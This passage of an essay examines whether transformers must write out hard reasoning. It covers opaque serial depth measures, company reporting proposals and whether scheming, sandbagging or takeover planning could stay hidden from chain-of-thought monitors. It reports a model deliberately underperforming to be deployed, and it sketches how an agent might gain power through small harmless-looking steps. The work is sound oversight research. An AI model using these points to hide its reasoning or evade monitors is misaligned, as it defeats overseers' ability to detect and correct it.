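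Li and colleagues trained small transformers on both problems. Some models had to answer at once, while others learned to write every intermediate result. A third group also had to answer at once but received the intermediate results as extra targets during training, which ruled out the extra training information as the only reason that writing steps helped. On permutations of five objects, the models without a chain of thought mostly stayed near 20%, the rate expected from guessing, while those that wrote their steps did far better. On repeated squaring, one layer was enough for a model that wrote its steps.

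The squaring experiment is weaker evidence than it looks. Li and colleagues note that it does not meet the conditions of the cryptographers' conjecture, because their moduli were primes below 1,000. For a prime p, one can first reduce the exponent modulo p − 1 and then replace even thousands of squarings with a few dozen multiplications, but the models failed to find this shortcut.

### How much extra depth or width is enough

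Letting a transformer's depth grow very slowly with input length is often enough to overcome the limits proved for fixed depth. In *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025), Merrill and Sabharwal proved that a number of layers proportional to log n, where n is the input length, is enough to recognize any regular language and to decide whether a path connects two points in a network. Doubling the input length therefore requires only a constant number of additional layers. If the standard conjectures hold, no fixed number of layers is enough for either task. Merrill and Sabharwal also trained models on regular languages and found that the depth needed closely matched the theory.

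Suppose that each level of the permutation tree takes three layers, a figure invented for illustration. A model with 100 layers could then fit 33 levels, enough to combine 2³³, or about 8.6 billion, rearrangements. The theorem that such a model must fail on long enough lists would still be true, but those lists would be longer than any text the model could read.

With unlimited width, even a shallow circuit can solve any problem by looking up the answer in a table of all possible inputs. For 1,024 rearrangements of five cups, the table would need 120¹⁰²⁴ entries, a number with more than 2,000 digits. For four rearrangements, it would need about 207 million, which a large model might conceivably hold. Because such tables are possible, the impossibility theorems assume polynomial width, and they exclude little when the input is short.

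Blank tokens, such as the row of dots described earlier, also give a model more room to compute. *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* (2025) proves that a transformer of fixed depth with polynomially many blank tokens can solve every problem in TC⁰ and nothing outside it. If the model also sends its states through some of its layers about log n times, it can solve exactly the problems in TC¹ without written steps. TC¹ is the class of threshold circuits whose depth grows like log n, and it contains all of NC¹ and L. With about (log n)² repetitions, the model can solve exactly the problems in TC², and so on. How much blank tokens help trained models is a separate, experimental question.

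### From growing inputs to a model of fixed size

Merrill and Sabharwal warned in their first paper that the limits apply only when the input length n is large enough, and that a practical transformer might solve difficult problems on short inputs. Li and colleagues found an example in their experiments. Their theorem implies that a model with fixed precision cannot tell odd from even once inputs are long enough, but a one-layer model learned to do this at the lengths they tried. They explain that their inputs were too short for the limit to matter, and that at such lengths 16-bit numbers behave like numbers whose precision grows with the input length.

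The early theorems also concern the worst case. They show that a shallow model must get some long input wrong, but not that it must get many wrong. *Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) rules out near-perfect accuracy for certain problems. It defines the ceiling of a task as the best accuracy that any shallow circuit can reach on randomly drawn inputs. One such task uses the 60 rearrangements of five objects that an even number of swaps can produce. When a long list of these must be combined into a single rearrangement, the ceiling is almost exactly 1 in 60, the accuracy of a blind guess. This result still assumes that TC⁰ is smaller than NC¹, because otherwise a shallow circuit could solve the problem outright.

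It follows that if someone replaces a model's chain of thought with text that doesn't depend on its content, the model's accuracy on long lists must fall to chance, however its developers trained it. He and colleagues checked this on small transformers. With their chains, the models composed lists of up to 128 elements without error. When the researchers replaced the chains with filler, random tokens or a fixed template, accuracy fell to between 1.5% and 1.9%, compared with 1.7% for guessing.

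The same experiments show roughly how long an input must be before models without a chain of thought fail. He and colleagues also trained models without a chain, supplying the correct running result at every position as a training target. A model with two layers kept track of about 8 elements, one with four layers about 30, and one with eight layers about 110. The limit is therefore visible in small models, but it grows faster than the number of layers, since four times the depth allowed nearly fourteen times the length.

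What a transformer can represent may differ greatly from what it learns. Liu and colleagues found that ordinary training often produces shortcuts, although theory doesn't guarantee them. The shortcuts failed on inputs unlike those in training, including longer ones. In another experiment, He and colleagues trained models to write only every k-th running result, which leaves k elements to combine per written step. These models did no better than chance for every k above 1, although models with the same number of layers had tracked about 30 elements without writing anything. Depth can hardly explain that failure, so the training must have missed a solution that the model could represent.

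Large models show the same thing. He and colleagues gave the problem to Qwen3 models, open models from Alibaba with 4 to 32 billion parameters, by describing it in words as a series of rotations of an object. Without a chain of thought, none of them scored above 3%, even with only four rotations. The largest scored 62% with its full chain. A two-layer transformer trained on the problem can handle a sequence twice as long without a chain, so the much deeper Qwen3 models failed because they lacked that training, and more of it might remove the need to write. Experiments in which a model fails without its chain are therefore weak evidence that the chain is necessary, unless we also know the limit of what a model can do without one.

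Even where the chain is necessary, He and colleagues stress, nothing in their theorems requires it to be faithful or readable by people.

The results on planning do not settle whether models must write out their hard thinking. Merrill and Sabharwal list planning among the problems that a transformer cannot solve exactly in one pass. The general problem is to decide whether any sequence of permitted actions leads from a given start to a given goal. It is among the hardest problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. The class of problems solvable with that much memory is proved to be larger than L, so in this case the limit on a single pass needs no unproved assumption. But a transformer that writes polynomially many tokens can solve only the problems in P, so it cannot solve the general planning problem either, unless a widely held conjecture is false.

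Brown-Cohen and colleagues cite a better candidate, planning in a Markov decision process, where actions have partly random results. An ordinary program can solve this problem in polynomial time, but theorists believe that low-depth circuits cannot. Written steps would therefore help on large enough instances. But the result concerns a procedure that must be right on every instance as the instances grow, whereas a model that plots something faces a single instance of a fixed size. It may need only a good enough plan, and its instance may have a shortcut. For any single instance, there is also a trivial circuit that outputs a correct plan built into it, much like the stored plan that Roger had to rule out.

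No theorem here proves that a given finite model must write down its planning. Proving that would require knowing how many serial steps the plan needs, allowing for every shortcut the model might have learned, and how many the model can perform before it outputs a token.

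## Measuring how long a computation can run unread

Anyone who knows a model's design can calculate an upper limit on how many serial steps the model can perform before it outputs a token, although nobody knows how many steps a dangerous plan needs. Brown-Cohen and colleagues at Google DeepMind developed a way to calculate this limit. They call the quantity opaque serial depth, which is the length of the longest computation a system can run without passing through something a person can read. The depth premise is a general statement about transformers, and this method makes it specific by giving a number for a particular model.

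### From layers to gates

People disagree about what counts as a layer, such as whether a step that only rescales the numbers is one. Circuit depth avoids this question because it depends only on the function the network computes.

The circuits that Brown-Cohen and colleagues use resemble the Boolean ones described earlier, except that each wire carries a number instead of a bit. A gate can add two numbers, multiply them, pick the larger, or apply a simple function to a single number. Because each gate takes at most two numbers, the circuit adds up a long list in rounds, just as the helpers combined the rearrangements of cups. Adding n numbers takes ⌈log₂ n⌉ levels of gates, where the brackets mean rounding up.

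The depth of a network is the depth of the shallowest circuit that computes the same function. The circuit's size can be at most polynomial in the network's number of parameters, which rules out lookup tables.

Finding the shallowest circuit that computes a network's function is probably intractable. But the network's own program describes one such circuit, and that circuit's depth is an upper bound on the minimum. All the published figures are upper bounds of this kind.

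Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate the method with a network that has one input, two hidden layers of four units each, and one output. Each hidden unit multiplies its inputs by learned weights, adds up the products, and replaces a negative total with zero.

- The first hidden layer has only one input to multiply, so it needs one level for the multiplication and one for the replacement, which makes 2.
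- The second hidden layer needs one level to multiply, two to add four products, and one for the replacement, which makes 4.
- The output needs one level to multiply and two to add four products, which makes 3.

The total depth is 2 + 4 + 3 = 9. The four units in a layer compute in parallel, so they add to the depth only through the sums that combine their results. If each hidden layer had 4,000 units instead of four, each of those sums would need 12 levels instead of two, and the total depth would be 29, only about three times the depth for a thousand times the width.

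The researcher first marks some values in a language model's computation as readable, normally the input and output tokens. The algorithm starts at each readable value and traces backward through the operations that produced it, adding up the depths of the operations along every route. Each route ends when it reaches another readable value. The largest total is the bound on opaque serial depth.

### What the count gives for Gemma 3

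Brown-Cohen and colleagues applied this to Gemma 3, a family of open models from Google. The smallest model has 1 billion parameters and 26 layers. In 22 of the layers, attention covers only the latest 512 tokens, and each of these layers has a depth of 169. In the other four, attention covers the whole text, up to about 32,000 tokens, and each has a depth of 181. The depths of all the layers add up to 22 × 169 + 4 × 181 = 4,442. Looking up the input token and scoring the possible output tokens adds 48, bringing the total to 4,490.

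The length of the text hardly affects the bound. If T is the number of tokens, the bound for this model is 4,370 + 8 log₂ T, so doubling the text adds 8 gates. The largest Gemma 3 model, with 27 billion parameters and 62 layers, has a bound of 11,662. It has 27 times as many parameters as the smallest model, but its bound is only 2.6 times as large.

A hand calculation like this can take several hours to check, so the team also released a program that reads a model's code and computes a bound within seconds. For the Gemma 3 models, its bounds are about 28% higher than those calculated by hand because it misses some ways to reduce the depth. For example, if the code multiplies six pairs of numbers, adds the products and then adds a constant, the program may count the last addition as a separate level. Someone working by hand would include the constant in the same sum, reducing the depth from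 5 to 4.

The program needs only a model's design, so it can also be used on models that nobody has trained. Brown-Cohen and colleagues tried it on a mixture-of-experts model, a transformer whose layers contain many alternative sub-networks and send each token through only a few of them. The model had 91 billion parameters and used 11 billion of them for any one token. The program gave it a depth of 4,096, compared with 11,268 for the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model. They conclude that mixture-of-experts designs probably reduce depth, but much of the difference comes from the number of layers they chose, since their example has 28 and the Gemma model has 48. The result does show that a developer can add many parameters without adding depth.

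### Which values count as readable

All these figures assume that people can read the tokens. If the smallest Gemma model writes 1,000 tokens and people can read them, the count restarts at each token and the opaque serial depth is still that of one forward pass. If people can't read them, the longest unread computation can be about 1,000 times as deep, or roughly 4.5 million gates. A judgement about readability can therefore change the result far more than any detail of the circuit.

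Brown-Cohen and colleagues offer no precise rule for making that judgement, but they suggest two ways to approach it. One is to test whether people can answer questions about the model's reasoning from the text alone, preferably when the model is trying to evade them. The other is to look at what training rewarded, since imitating human writing favours readable text and reinforcement learning on results does not. They think human text still shapes the chain of thought much more than reinforcement learning does, but warn that a large increase in reinforcement learning could change that.

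Redwood Research proposes one. In its version of opaque serial depth, a value counts as readable if it is "natural-language-rooted", which requires three things:

- The model first learned to produce this kind of output by imitating media that people understand. Code, images and audio qualify as well as prose, and so does text from other models that meet the standard.
- Developers have not added outputs that lack a meaning from that early training, such as thousands of new symbols for the model to use as it likes.
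- Developers have not altered the model so that it treats its tokens as a different type of data.

The third condition closes a loophole. Developers could train one network to turn a model's internal state into long passages of text and another to turn the text back into the same state. The passages might look like English, but training would have shaped them to carry the internal state, so Redwood Research would not count them as readable. For a similar reason, Redwood excludes any output if developers passed training corrections backward through it from later computation. Such corrections can gradually reshape an output until it is useful to the next part of the network but meaningless to a person.

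A chain of thought still qualifies under this rule after ordinary further training, even if that training makes the text illegible. If months of reinforcement learning lead a model to fill its reasoning with abbreviations that nobody can follow, its depth by this measure stays the same, although people can read much less of what it computes. The measure applies only to the depth premise, and the readability premise needs other tests.

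### Why depth has grown slowly

For a standard transformer, Redwood Research gives the approximation

depth ≈ L × (4⌈log₂ d⌉ + ⌈log₂ S⌉ + 17),

where L is the number of layers, d is the number of values in the state at each position, and S is the length of the text in tokens. The term with d appears four times because each layer computes four sums, one after another, over lists about as long as the state or a few times longer. The term with S comes from attention, which takes a weighted average over positions. The 17 covers the comparison of queries with keys and various smaller operations.

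The essay *The Specter Of Neuralese* estimates that the largest current models probably have around 100 layers. For example, a model might have L = 100, d = 16,384 and S = 1,048,576. These figures are invented, but they are convenient because 16,384 is 2¹⁴ and 1,048,576 is 2²⁰. Each layer would have a depth of 4 × 14 + 20 + 17 = 93, so the whole model would have a depth of 9,300.

If its developers double the number of layers, the depth doubles to 18,600. If they double the width instead, log₂ d rises from 14 to 15, each layer has a depth of 97, and the total is 9,700, an increase of about 4%. Doubling the length of the text adds about 1%. Yet doubling the width roughly quadruples the parameters in the layers, while doubling the number of layers only doubles them. A company that enlarges its models mainly by widening them gets much more parallel computation but little extra depth.

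Developers of open models have evidently done something like this. Redwood Research finds that depth has grown roughly as the fourth root of the number of parameters a model uses for each token, so a model that uses 16 times as many is only about twice as deep. Roger had earlier made a similar assumption, that the best number of layers grows as the number of parameters to the power 0.3. If parameters grow as the square root of training computation, as a standard rule recommends, and training computation keeps growing fivefold a year, depth will grow by a factor of 5^(1/8) ≈ 1.22 a year, doubling every three to four years and taking more than eleven years to increase tenfold.

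No open model that reasons in a chain of thought has a depth above 17,000. The depths of closed models are not public, but Redwood Research would be surprised if any exceeded twice that figure.

Two open models, Kimi-K3 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, are much deeper for their number of layers than the rest. Kimi-K3 has layers that carry a running state along the text. Each token depends on earlier text through a circuit that is fairly shallow but deeper than the one for ordinary attention. Redwood Research finds this somewhat concerning, though probably less so than if Kimi-K3 had reached the same depth by adding ordinary layers.

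DeepSeek-V4-Pro's depth looks more like an error in the measure. Twice in each of its 61 layers, the model repeatedly rescales a set of 16 numbers. Each round of rescaling depends on the one before, so each use of this procedure adds about 100 to the depth, for a total of about 12,200 (100 × 2 × 61). The procedure has no learned parameters and handles very little information, so it can hardly be working out a plan, however many steps it takes. Redwood Research calls this a flaw in its definition and suggests that larger gates, which could take in all 16 numbers at once, would reduce each use of the procedure to a single step, although the definition would then need other changes.

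### Four units for the same model

The smallest Gemma 3 model has a depth of 4,490 by the first method and 1,954 by Redwood Research's. The figures differ because the methods define a gate differently, not because either team made a mistake. Redwood Research lets a gate compute any function of two 32-bit values, so one gate can multiply two numbers by fixed weights, add the products and replace a negative total with zero. The first method needs three levels for this. Gemma's internal numbers have only 16 bits, so two fit on each wire, which saves another level in many sums.

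Roger had used a third unit, the serial operation, in *Will early transformative AIs primarily use text to store intermediate thoughts and memories?*, a post that set up a prediction market question. Part of his definition of an AI that "primarily" uses text was that every path of more than 100,000 serial operations must pass through a format made mostly of words or pieces of words. The words must make sense to at least some human speakers, but they need not describe the reasoning faithfully. He also required the system to use at least a million serial operations for an answer, to exclude systems that barely reason.

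Roger counted only heavy operations such as matrix multiplications. An ordinary layer has four, two for attention and two for the small network that follows, so one pass of GPT-3 takes about 400. His limit of 100,000 would allow 250 such passes before a system produced a readable token.

The depth of today's deepest open models, 17,000 gates, can't be compared directly with Roger's limit of 100,000 operations because the units differ. The 100-layer model in the worked example has a depth of 9,300 gates but performs only about 400 of Roger's operations, or 1/250 of his limit.

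The table below gives measurements for two Gemma models in each unit. The third row uses Redwood Research's approximation, which is within about 1% of its detailed count for the smaller model.

| Unit | Gemma 3 1B | Gemma 3 27B | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layers | 26 | 62 | 2.4 |
| Roger's heavy operations | 104 | 248 | 2.4 |
| Redwood Research's gates, by its formula | 1,976 | 5,332 | 2.7 |
| Brown-Cohen and colleagues' gates | 4,490 | 11,662 | 2.6 |

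Depending on the unit, the depth figures for one model differ by a factor of more than 170, but the ratio between the two models stays between 2.4 and 2.7. A figure such as "a depth of 5,000" therefore needs a stated unit, while the claim that one model is about two and a half times as deep as the other holds in any of these units.

### How much a ceiling rules out

Overestimating depth is the safer mistake for a supervisor, since the true minimum can only be lower than the estimate. A model may also use much less depth than its design allows, as experiments by He and colleagues with untrained skills suggest. But a limit on what a model can do in one pass doesn't show that any particular task exceeds that limit.

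Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, doubts that ceilings of this size are much use. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?*, an essay about OpenAI's newest flagship model, quotes him on what experts in circuit complexity told him about such arguments. The experts have so far agreed that a bound on depth achieves little unless it is very low. If the depth is in the hundreds, Irving wrote, "this is a fake bound". He compared it to a company announcing that it monitors the chain of thought without giving the monitor's error rate.

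The essay assumes that Irving meant hundreds of layers, because existing models already perform more than a hundred serial operations in a pass. Even if he did, models with around 100 layers are close to the range he dismisses.

Some arithmetic with the previous section's classes supports him, because it shows that a "shallow" model can still do deep computations on texts of realistic length. A problem in NC¹ needs only a circuit whose depth grows like log n. For a text of about a million tokens, the longest the example model can read, log₂ n is 20, its square is 400 and its cube is 8,000. A circuit 9,300 gates deep is deeper than even the cube.

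The ceiling still excludes some computations. If the cryptographers' conjecture about repeated squaring is right, no model of this depth can perform a million squarings in a row without writing, though a model that writes can do so with enough tokens. But a chain of a hundred simple steps, with one step per layer, would fit in a single pass even if each step depended on the one before. Irving's objection is therefore strongest for short plans, and we can't use a bound on depth to identify them.

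It applies even more strongly to Roger's limit of 100,000 operations. Roger noted that if a neuron takes a millisecond to process a signal and fire, a human brain can perform 100,000 serial operations in 100 seconds. By that rough comparison, a system could think silently for the equivalent of 100 seconds, write a word, and still count as primarily using text. Roger's definition suits a bet about which kind of system will arrive first, but a supervisor would want a much lower limit.

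Depth also doesn't measure parallel work. If several agents passed internal vectors to one another once, the depth of the combined system might rise only severalfold, while the computation hidden from people could grow with the number of agents. Redwood Research proposes tracking the total computation in any such system separately.

The depth figure also does not measure whether the readable values explain the system's reasoning. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a system whose first readable state is "The answer is 8" and whose next is "The answer is 7". A person can see that the answer changed, but not why. Chains of thought usually explain more than this because models imitate people who write out their reasoning.

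### Reporting a number before training

Redwood Research accepts that its measure is an imperfect proxy and wants companies to use it alongside direct tests. Its main argument for the measure is that a company can calculate depth from a design, a training plan and how it intends to run the model, before it spends anything on training. Direct tests of whether people can follow the chain of thought require a trained model, and their results depend on which tasks the testers choose and how hard they push the model to hide things.

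The definition doesn't consider whether the text is legible. If it required legible English, a company couldn't be sure of its model's depth until training had finished. The requirement would also encourage the company to train the text to look clean, which might make the text less honest. Redwood Research weakly favours leaving legibility out for these reasons. That seems sensible for a figure meant to inform design choices, provided nobody treats a low figure as evidence that a finished model's reasoning is readable.

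The measure is best at detecting a change of design. Under standard designs, depth grows by perhaps a fifth each year. A model that fed its internal state back to its first layer for 1,000 steps, without passing it through readable text, could be 1,000 times as deep as one pass. Neither the choice of gate nor DeepSeek's rescaling procedure could hide a jump of that size. A quirk of the circuit can produce a twofold difference, so the measure is less reliable for differences that small.

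OpenAI publicly claimed a difference of this smaller size in September 2026, after a news report that GPT-6 Astra was a looped transformer, which sends its state through the same layers several times before emitting a token. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, responded that the depth of Astra's computation was "within a factor of two of GPT-4". This ratio is informative without a unit, but outsiders cannot convert it into an absolute depth because they do not know GPT-4's depth.

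Ryan Greenblatt, one of the researchers behind Redwood Research's measure, pointed out that the statement could also be true if the number of loops were adjustable and OpenAI had set it low for now. In that case, the company could greatly increase the depth later without training a new model. He asked whether the model would perform much better with more loops, perhaps after a little extra training. Knowing the depth at which OpenAI runs the model today is not enough to answer that question.

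Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) describes a more useful report, in which companies would publish the rough range of depths across their most capable general-purpose models and explain how they calculated it. Ideally, they would give each depth as a multiple of an open model's depth, applying the same circuit-shortening tricks to both models. Outside evaluators would verify the figures. They might not need to see the designs, because staff interviews and a whistleblower channel could be enough.

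The reports would cover every internal model at least as capable as the best public model from six months earlier, including research prototypes that the company never intends to release. Redwood Research includes prototypes partly because a company can abandon a design more easily before building its main products on it.

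## Whether dangerous planning needs many steps in sequence

A company can report how many serial steps its model can take in one pass, but that number is reassuring only if harmful acts need more steps, as the difficulty premise claims. A supervisor can accept a model that multiplies large numbers without writing out the steps, but for safety the premise has to hold for deception, sabotage and takeover, which require very different amounts of thinking.

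### Planning, recognition and habit

Suppose an AI agent wants to gain control of a large company over several months. Whom it should win over next depends on who would object, which depends on what those people will have learned by then, which depends on whom it approached earlier. The agent has to work through these questions in order, and a single forward pass may be too short for that.

A model can also recognise an opportunity without reasoning through many steps. If an agent is looking for a familiar type of flaw in a million lines of software, it can examine all the passages at once, because a flaw in line 40 seldom depends on line 900,000. The search takes an enormous amount of work, but little of it has to be done in sequence. Similarly, a fraudster can see immediately that a stranger is lonely and trusting.

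A dangerous act may also be a habit. A model rewarded in training for pleasing users may learn to report that a job is finished when it isn't. It needs no plan when the user asks, because training has already taught it to give the pleasing answer.

Only planning that needs many steps in sequence could force a model to write out its reasoning. Most real abilities combine sequential and non-sequential work, and nobody has measured the proportions, so the classification below is a judgement.

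| Ability | What it mostly draws on | When it needs long planning |
|---|---|---|
| Flattering users or overstating success | Habit | Hardly ever |
| Finding familiar kinds of software flaw | Parallel recognition | When several flaws matter only in combination |
| Persuading one person in one conversation | Recognition and habit | When the effect has to last for months |
| Underperforming on purpose | A few inferences | When the performance has to withstand an investigation |
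| Taking over institutions that resist | Sequential planning | Nearly always, unless the opponents are very weak |

### Why a new plan takes many steps

*The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (Liu, Preechakul and colleagues, 2025) uses Sudoku to illustrate the difference between parallel and serial work. A solver can fill many of the blanks in an easy puzzle independently, but in a hard one each blank depends on the others. The paper hypothesizes that many important problems, including physical simulation, mathematical reasoning and sequential decision-making, resemble the hard puzzle, and that progress on them therefore requires more serial computation.

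A much older theorem applies to decisions. In a Markov decision process, a planner sees the current state and chooses an action, and the next state depends partly on chance. A policy is a plan that gives an action for every state. In *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes*, Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis (1987) proved that finding the best policy is complete for P. This means the problem is in P, and a fast parallel method for it would give one for every problem in P, which theorists think very unlikely. If they are right, making a model slightly deeper as its inputs grow would not be enough here, though it is enough for the lists of rearranged cups.

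Chance makes planning difficult because the value of each choice depends on the best responses to everything that could follow it, so the planner has to work backward from the end. For example, a climber deciding whether to set out at noon needs to know how bad it would be to get caught in a storm halfway up at two o'clock. That depends on the best thing to do in the storm, which depends on what might happen after that.

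Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis showed that parallel computation can solve a planning problem very fast if every action has only one possible result. A plan is then a route, and processors working in parallel can join short routes into longer ones in a few rounds. A long plan therefore doesn't necessarily take many sequential steps to compute. But a takeover plan would have to deal with people whose reactions are uncertain, so it looks more like a problem where actions have several possible results, which this finding doesn't cover.

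There is also some experimental support. Liu and colleagues cite results from Hex, a board game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides. Programs at every level of training played better when they searched more during the game, and only programs that searched played perfectly. But search can run partly in parallel, so this doesn't isolate the effect of serial steps. A comparison from simulated robotics isolates it better. A network with 8 layers of 256 units controlled a humanoid body better than one with 4 layers of 4,096 units, although the wider network had roughly a hundred times as many parameters. Controlling a body is very different from dangerous planning, but the result does show that extra width did not make up for having fewer layers in this task.

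### Whether training could store the plan as a habit

Roger argued that training would not turn a takeover plan into a reflex, because it gives no reward for completing the first 1% of one. Complexity theory gives his argument some support. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis also studied planners who see only part of the situation, like a plotter that doesn't know what its overseers have noticed. They found that such planners most likely have no efficient way to carry out the best policy, even after unlimited computation beforehand. Training is a kind of computation beforehand, so it could not produce a perfect reflex for the hardest of these problems.

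Allender, Arora, Kearns and colleagues (2002) consider how large a policy must be if it picks actions without step-by-step planning. They give a family of decision problems that have short descriptions, but whose best policies no standard type of formula or network can represent compactly. A model of reasonable size therefore could not store the best policies for those problems.

These results concern the best policy on especially difficult problems, and planning a takeover may not be one of them. Roger's argument also applies only to the plan as a whole, while ordinary training rewards many of the plan's parts. A model that learns to run a business is rewarded for winning people's trust, finding money and getting access to the systems it needs. It could acquire reflexes for all of these without ever being rewarded for takeover, and would then only have to plan how to combine them.

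### How good the plan has to be

A model planning something dangerous may not need many steps in sequence, because it faces only one situation and an adequate plan may be enough. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a parallel method may handle most instances that occur in practice, and that an approximate answer may be good enough. They prove that even an approximately optimal policy is inherently serial in certain decision problems, but they constructed those problems for the proof.

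One way to approximate is to look only a few moves ahead and estimate the rest. This limits the number of serial steps, and Liu and colleagues recommend it as a practical way to handle serial problems. It is also a problem for the difficulty premise, because a model with harmful aims could reduce its serial steps in the same way.

The partly hidden case is a reason not to take the theorems too literally. Finding the best plan in that case is so hard that even a model that writes at length could not always do it. People could not always do it either, but they have still carried out successful conspiracies.

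A lack of serial steps probably makes plans worse. Liu and colleagues think that language models learn both shallow rules of thumb and deeper, more general procedures, and fall back on the shallow ones when they have too little computation to run the others. The resulting behaviour is fast but brittle. If that applies to harmful behaviour too, a model that cannot write out its reasoning might still attempt something harmful, only more clumsily. A clumsy attempt is more likely, though not certain, to fail and alert people.

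### The reasoning a schemer needs

Some of the most worrying behaviour comes well before any takeover. Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, a long philosophical report, examines whether advanced models might perform well in training in order to gain power later, which he calls scheming. He separates three kinds of reasoning that a schemer needs and an honest model doesn't:

- It has to conclude that doing well in training serves its long-term goal.
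- It has to keep checking whether the time has come to escape or take over.
- If it also wants to undermine people's safety work in the meantime, it has to plan that and avoid being caught. This part is optional.

People who worry most about scheming tend to think all of this is easy for a sophisticated model. Carlsmith thinks only the decision to do well in training is plausibly quite easy. He thinks checking whether the time has come to act is harder, at least for models somewhat above human level. He compares it to deciding whether now is really the moment to start a coup in a state where the police watch everyone, control much of the news and constantly try to trick people into revealing themselves. Active sabotage is harder still, because a saboteur in the Manhattan Project would have had to act differently from a loyal employee, while a spy who only pretended to be loyal could have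 acted exactly like one.

Carlsmith also offers a rough calculation. Suppose a model has 1,000 layers and performs fewer than 10,000 serial steps per input, and that deciding to play along with training takes at least ten steps. The decision then uses about 0.1% of the available steps. He wanted to know whether training would favour models that don't spend steps on this decision, and he thought the effect might be real but that larger effects could easily outweigh it. The same numbers count against the difficulty premise, because a decision that takes a thousandth of the steps in a pass doesn't need to be written down.

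The calculation counts each step of reasoning as a single operation in the network. If each step instead took ten layers (a made-up figure), ten steps would use all the layers of a 100-layer model. So the estimate cannot show whether a current model could make the decision in one pass.

Dangerous planning may not need many steps in sequence every time, because a model need not reach the same decision afresh. Carlsmith points out that it could store the conclusion "do well in training" and act on it afterwards. Training might fix that conclusion in place and remove the goals that first led to it, so that the model acts from habit rather than serial reasoning. It is harder to store a conclusion about whether there is an opportunity to carry out the plan, because the answer changes with the situation.

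### Small choices that need only a few inferences

Sandbagging, or underperforming on purpose, is the clearest case of a harmful choice that may need very little thought. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), a critical comparison of research on AI scheming with earlier research on ape language, describes an experiment in which researchers gave a model the goal of advancing mathematics and told it that it would not be deployed if more than 50% of its answers were correct. The model did worse than it had without that warning, and it wrote in its chain of thought that it needed to underperform.

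The model's goal is to do mathematics, it can do so only if deployed, and a high score prevents deployment, so it should give a wrong answer. This reasoning takes only about four inferences, and most of the premises are in the prompt.

Rohan Subramani, who tested how many linked facts GPT-6 Astra can combine without writing, has published guesses about how many inferences different behaviours need. He guesses zero to three for simple sandbagging, and a moderate to high number for sandbagging that nobody can detect even with many techniques. For a model that copies itself out of a company's computers or takes over, he guesses "a lot", and says he can't be more specific because he doesn't know how to do these things. These are one person's guesses, but their order seems right. His tests suggested that Astra could manage roughly four or five inferences silently, so if both estimates are near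 the truth, a model could already do simple sandbagging without writing anything.

So far, models that underperform on purpose ("sandbag") have tended to write about it. *In-Context Environments Induce Evaluation-Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found no case of sandbagging that arose entirely outside the chain of thought. That is good news for monitoring, but because the task was so short, it is only evidence that models tend to reason about sandbagging in text, not that they have to.

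*Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024) calls scheming reasoning visible if a monitor can easily detect it in the model's outputs, obfuscated if it is in the outputs but could go unnoticed, and hidden if the model needs no intermediate output. The difficulty premise could rule out hidden reasoning about a takeover, but it could hardly rule out hidden reasoning about deliberately giving a wrong answer on a test. Obfuscated reasoning remains possible in both cases.

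### Plans that a model does not have to find

A model that reads somebody else's plan may only need to recognise that it is a good one, even if the plan was hard to find. Checking a solution can take fewer steps in sequence than finding it. A completed Sudoku needs 27 separate checks, one for each row, column and box, and 27 people could do them simultaneously, however hard the puzzle was to solve. Some models can also recall the argument for scheming instead of deriving it. Carlsmith notes that when he asked GPT-4 about deceptive alignment, an older name for scheming, it explained the idea competently from memory.

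This objection is stronger for the decision to scheme than for planning a takeover. The argument for scheming is general and appears in many published texts, but a model would have to adapt a published takeover plan to particular institutions and to people who may also have read it. To check the plan, the model would have to work out how those people would react, which would still take much of the serial reasoning. If the plan arrives in a prompt or a message from another model, a supervisor can read it there.

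A long series of acts may also not require a long series of thoughts. A strong chess player can beat a beginner in forty moves while looking only a move or two ahead, because the board preserves the results of earlier moves. An agent might similarly choose, in each pass, whichever ordinary step gives it slightly more money, access or trust. The record would show every act, but each could look harmless. The supervisor would find no plan in the text, because the model never made one, and would have to notice where the acts were leading. Reading the model's reasoning would then achieve little, even if the depth premise and the text premise were both true.

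The chess example depends on the opponent being a beginner, because the same player would have to calculate against an equal. Carlsmith makes a similar point about deception. Lying usually takes extra thought because a liar has to invent details and keep them consistent, while an honest person can remember what happened. But an adult deceiving children needs little extra thought. An AI far better than people at persuasion or hacking might therefore succeed with simple rules of thumb, as Roger feared, even if a human-level AI would need thousands of steps for the same task.

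Defenders can partly control how many steps a dangerous act needs. Carlsmith suggests putting models under more time pressure, limiting their computing power, making them plan in readable text, and setting traps that take more thought to tell from real opportunities. He warns that some of these measures come close to using less capable models, which would reduce the danger but which companies have reasons to avoid.

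## How a model takes several reasoning steps in one pass

If a harmful act requires four inferences, a model has to write out its reasoning only if it can't make all four silently. The number of layers limits how many steps a model can take in one pass, but a trained model may take fewer. Researchers have therefore looked inside models as they answer multi-step questions without writing out any reasoning. They have found real chains of two or three steps within a single pass, often alongside shortcuts that skip the intermediate steps.

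### One question through the layers

In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) studied incomplete sentences such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is". To complete this one by reasoning, a model has to retrieve John Lennon's name and then use it to retrieve Yoko Ono's, but it writes only the second name.

To find out where each name appears, the researchers copied the model's internal state at one position and layer into a second prompt designed to make the model describe that state. If the model then wrote about John Lennon, the copied state must have encoded him. They also discarded questions that a model could answer with part of the question missing, because a model that completes "The spouse of Imagine is" with Yoko Ono may just associate her with the song.

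In LLaMA 3 8B, an open 32-layer model from Meta, the intermediate name (John Lennon in this example) first showed up at the word "Imagine", at about layer 9 on average for questions of this kind that the model got right. Attention carried the information to the last word of the prompt, "is", where the final answer first showed up at about layer 13 or 14. The upper layers then turned the answer into a prediction of the next token. The method found the intermediate name in only 46% of these questions, so it doesn't show that the model always took this route.

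The order matters because a model stores much of its factual knowledge in particular layers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the fact about Lennon's marriage sits in layers 10 to 14. A model that identifies Lennon by layer 9 can look up his wife. A model that identifies him only at layer 16 has already passed the layers that store the answer, so it fails even though it has both facts. Writing "John Lennon" would fix this, because the model would then process the name from layer 1.

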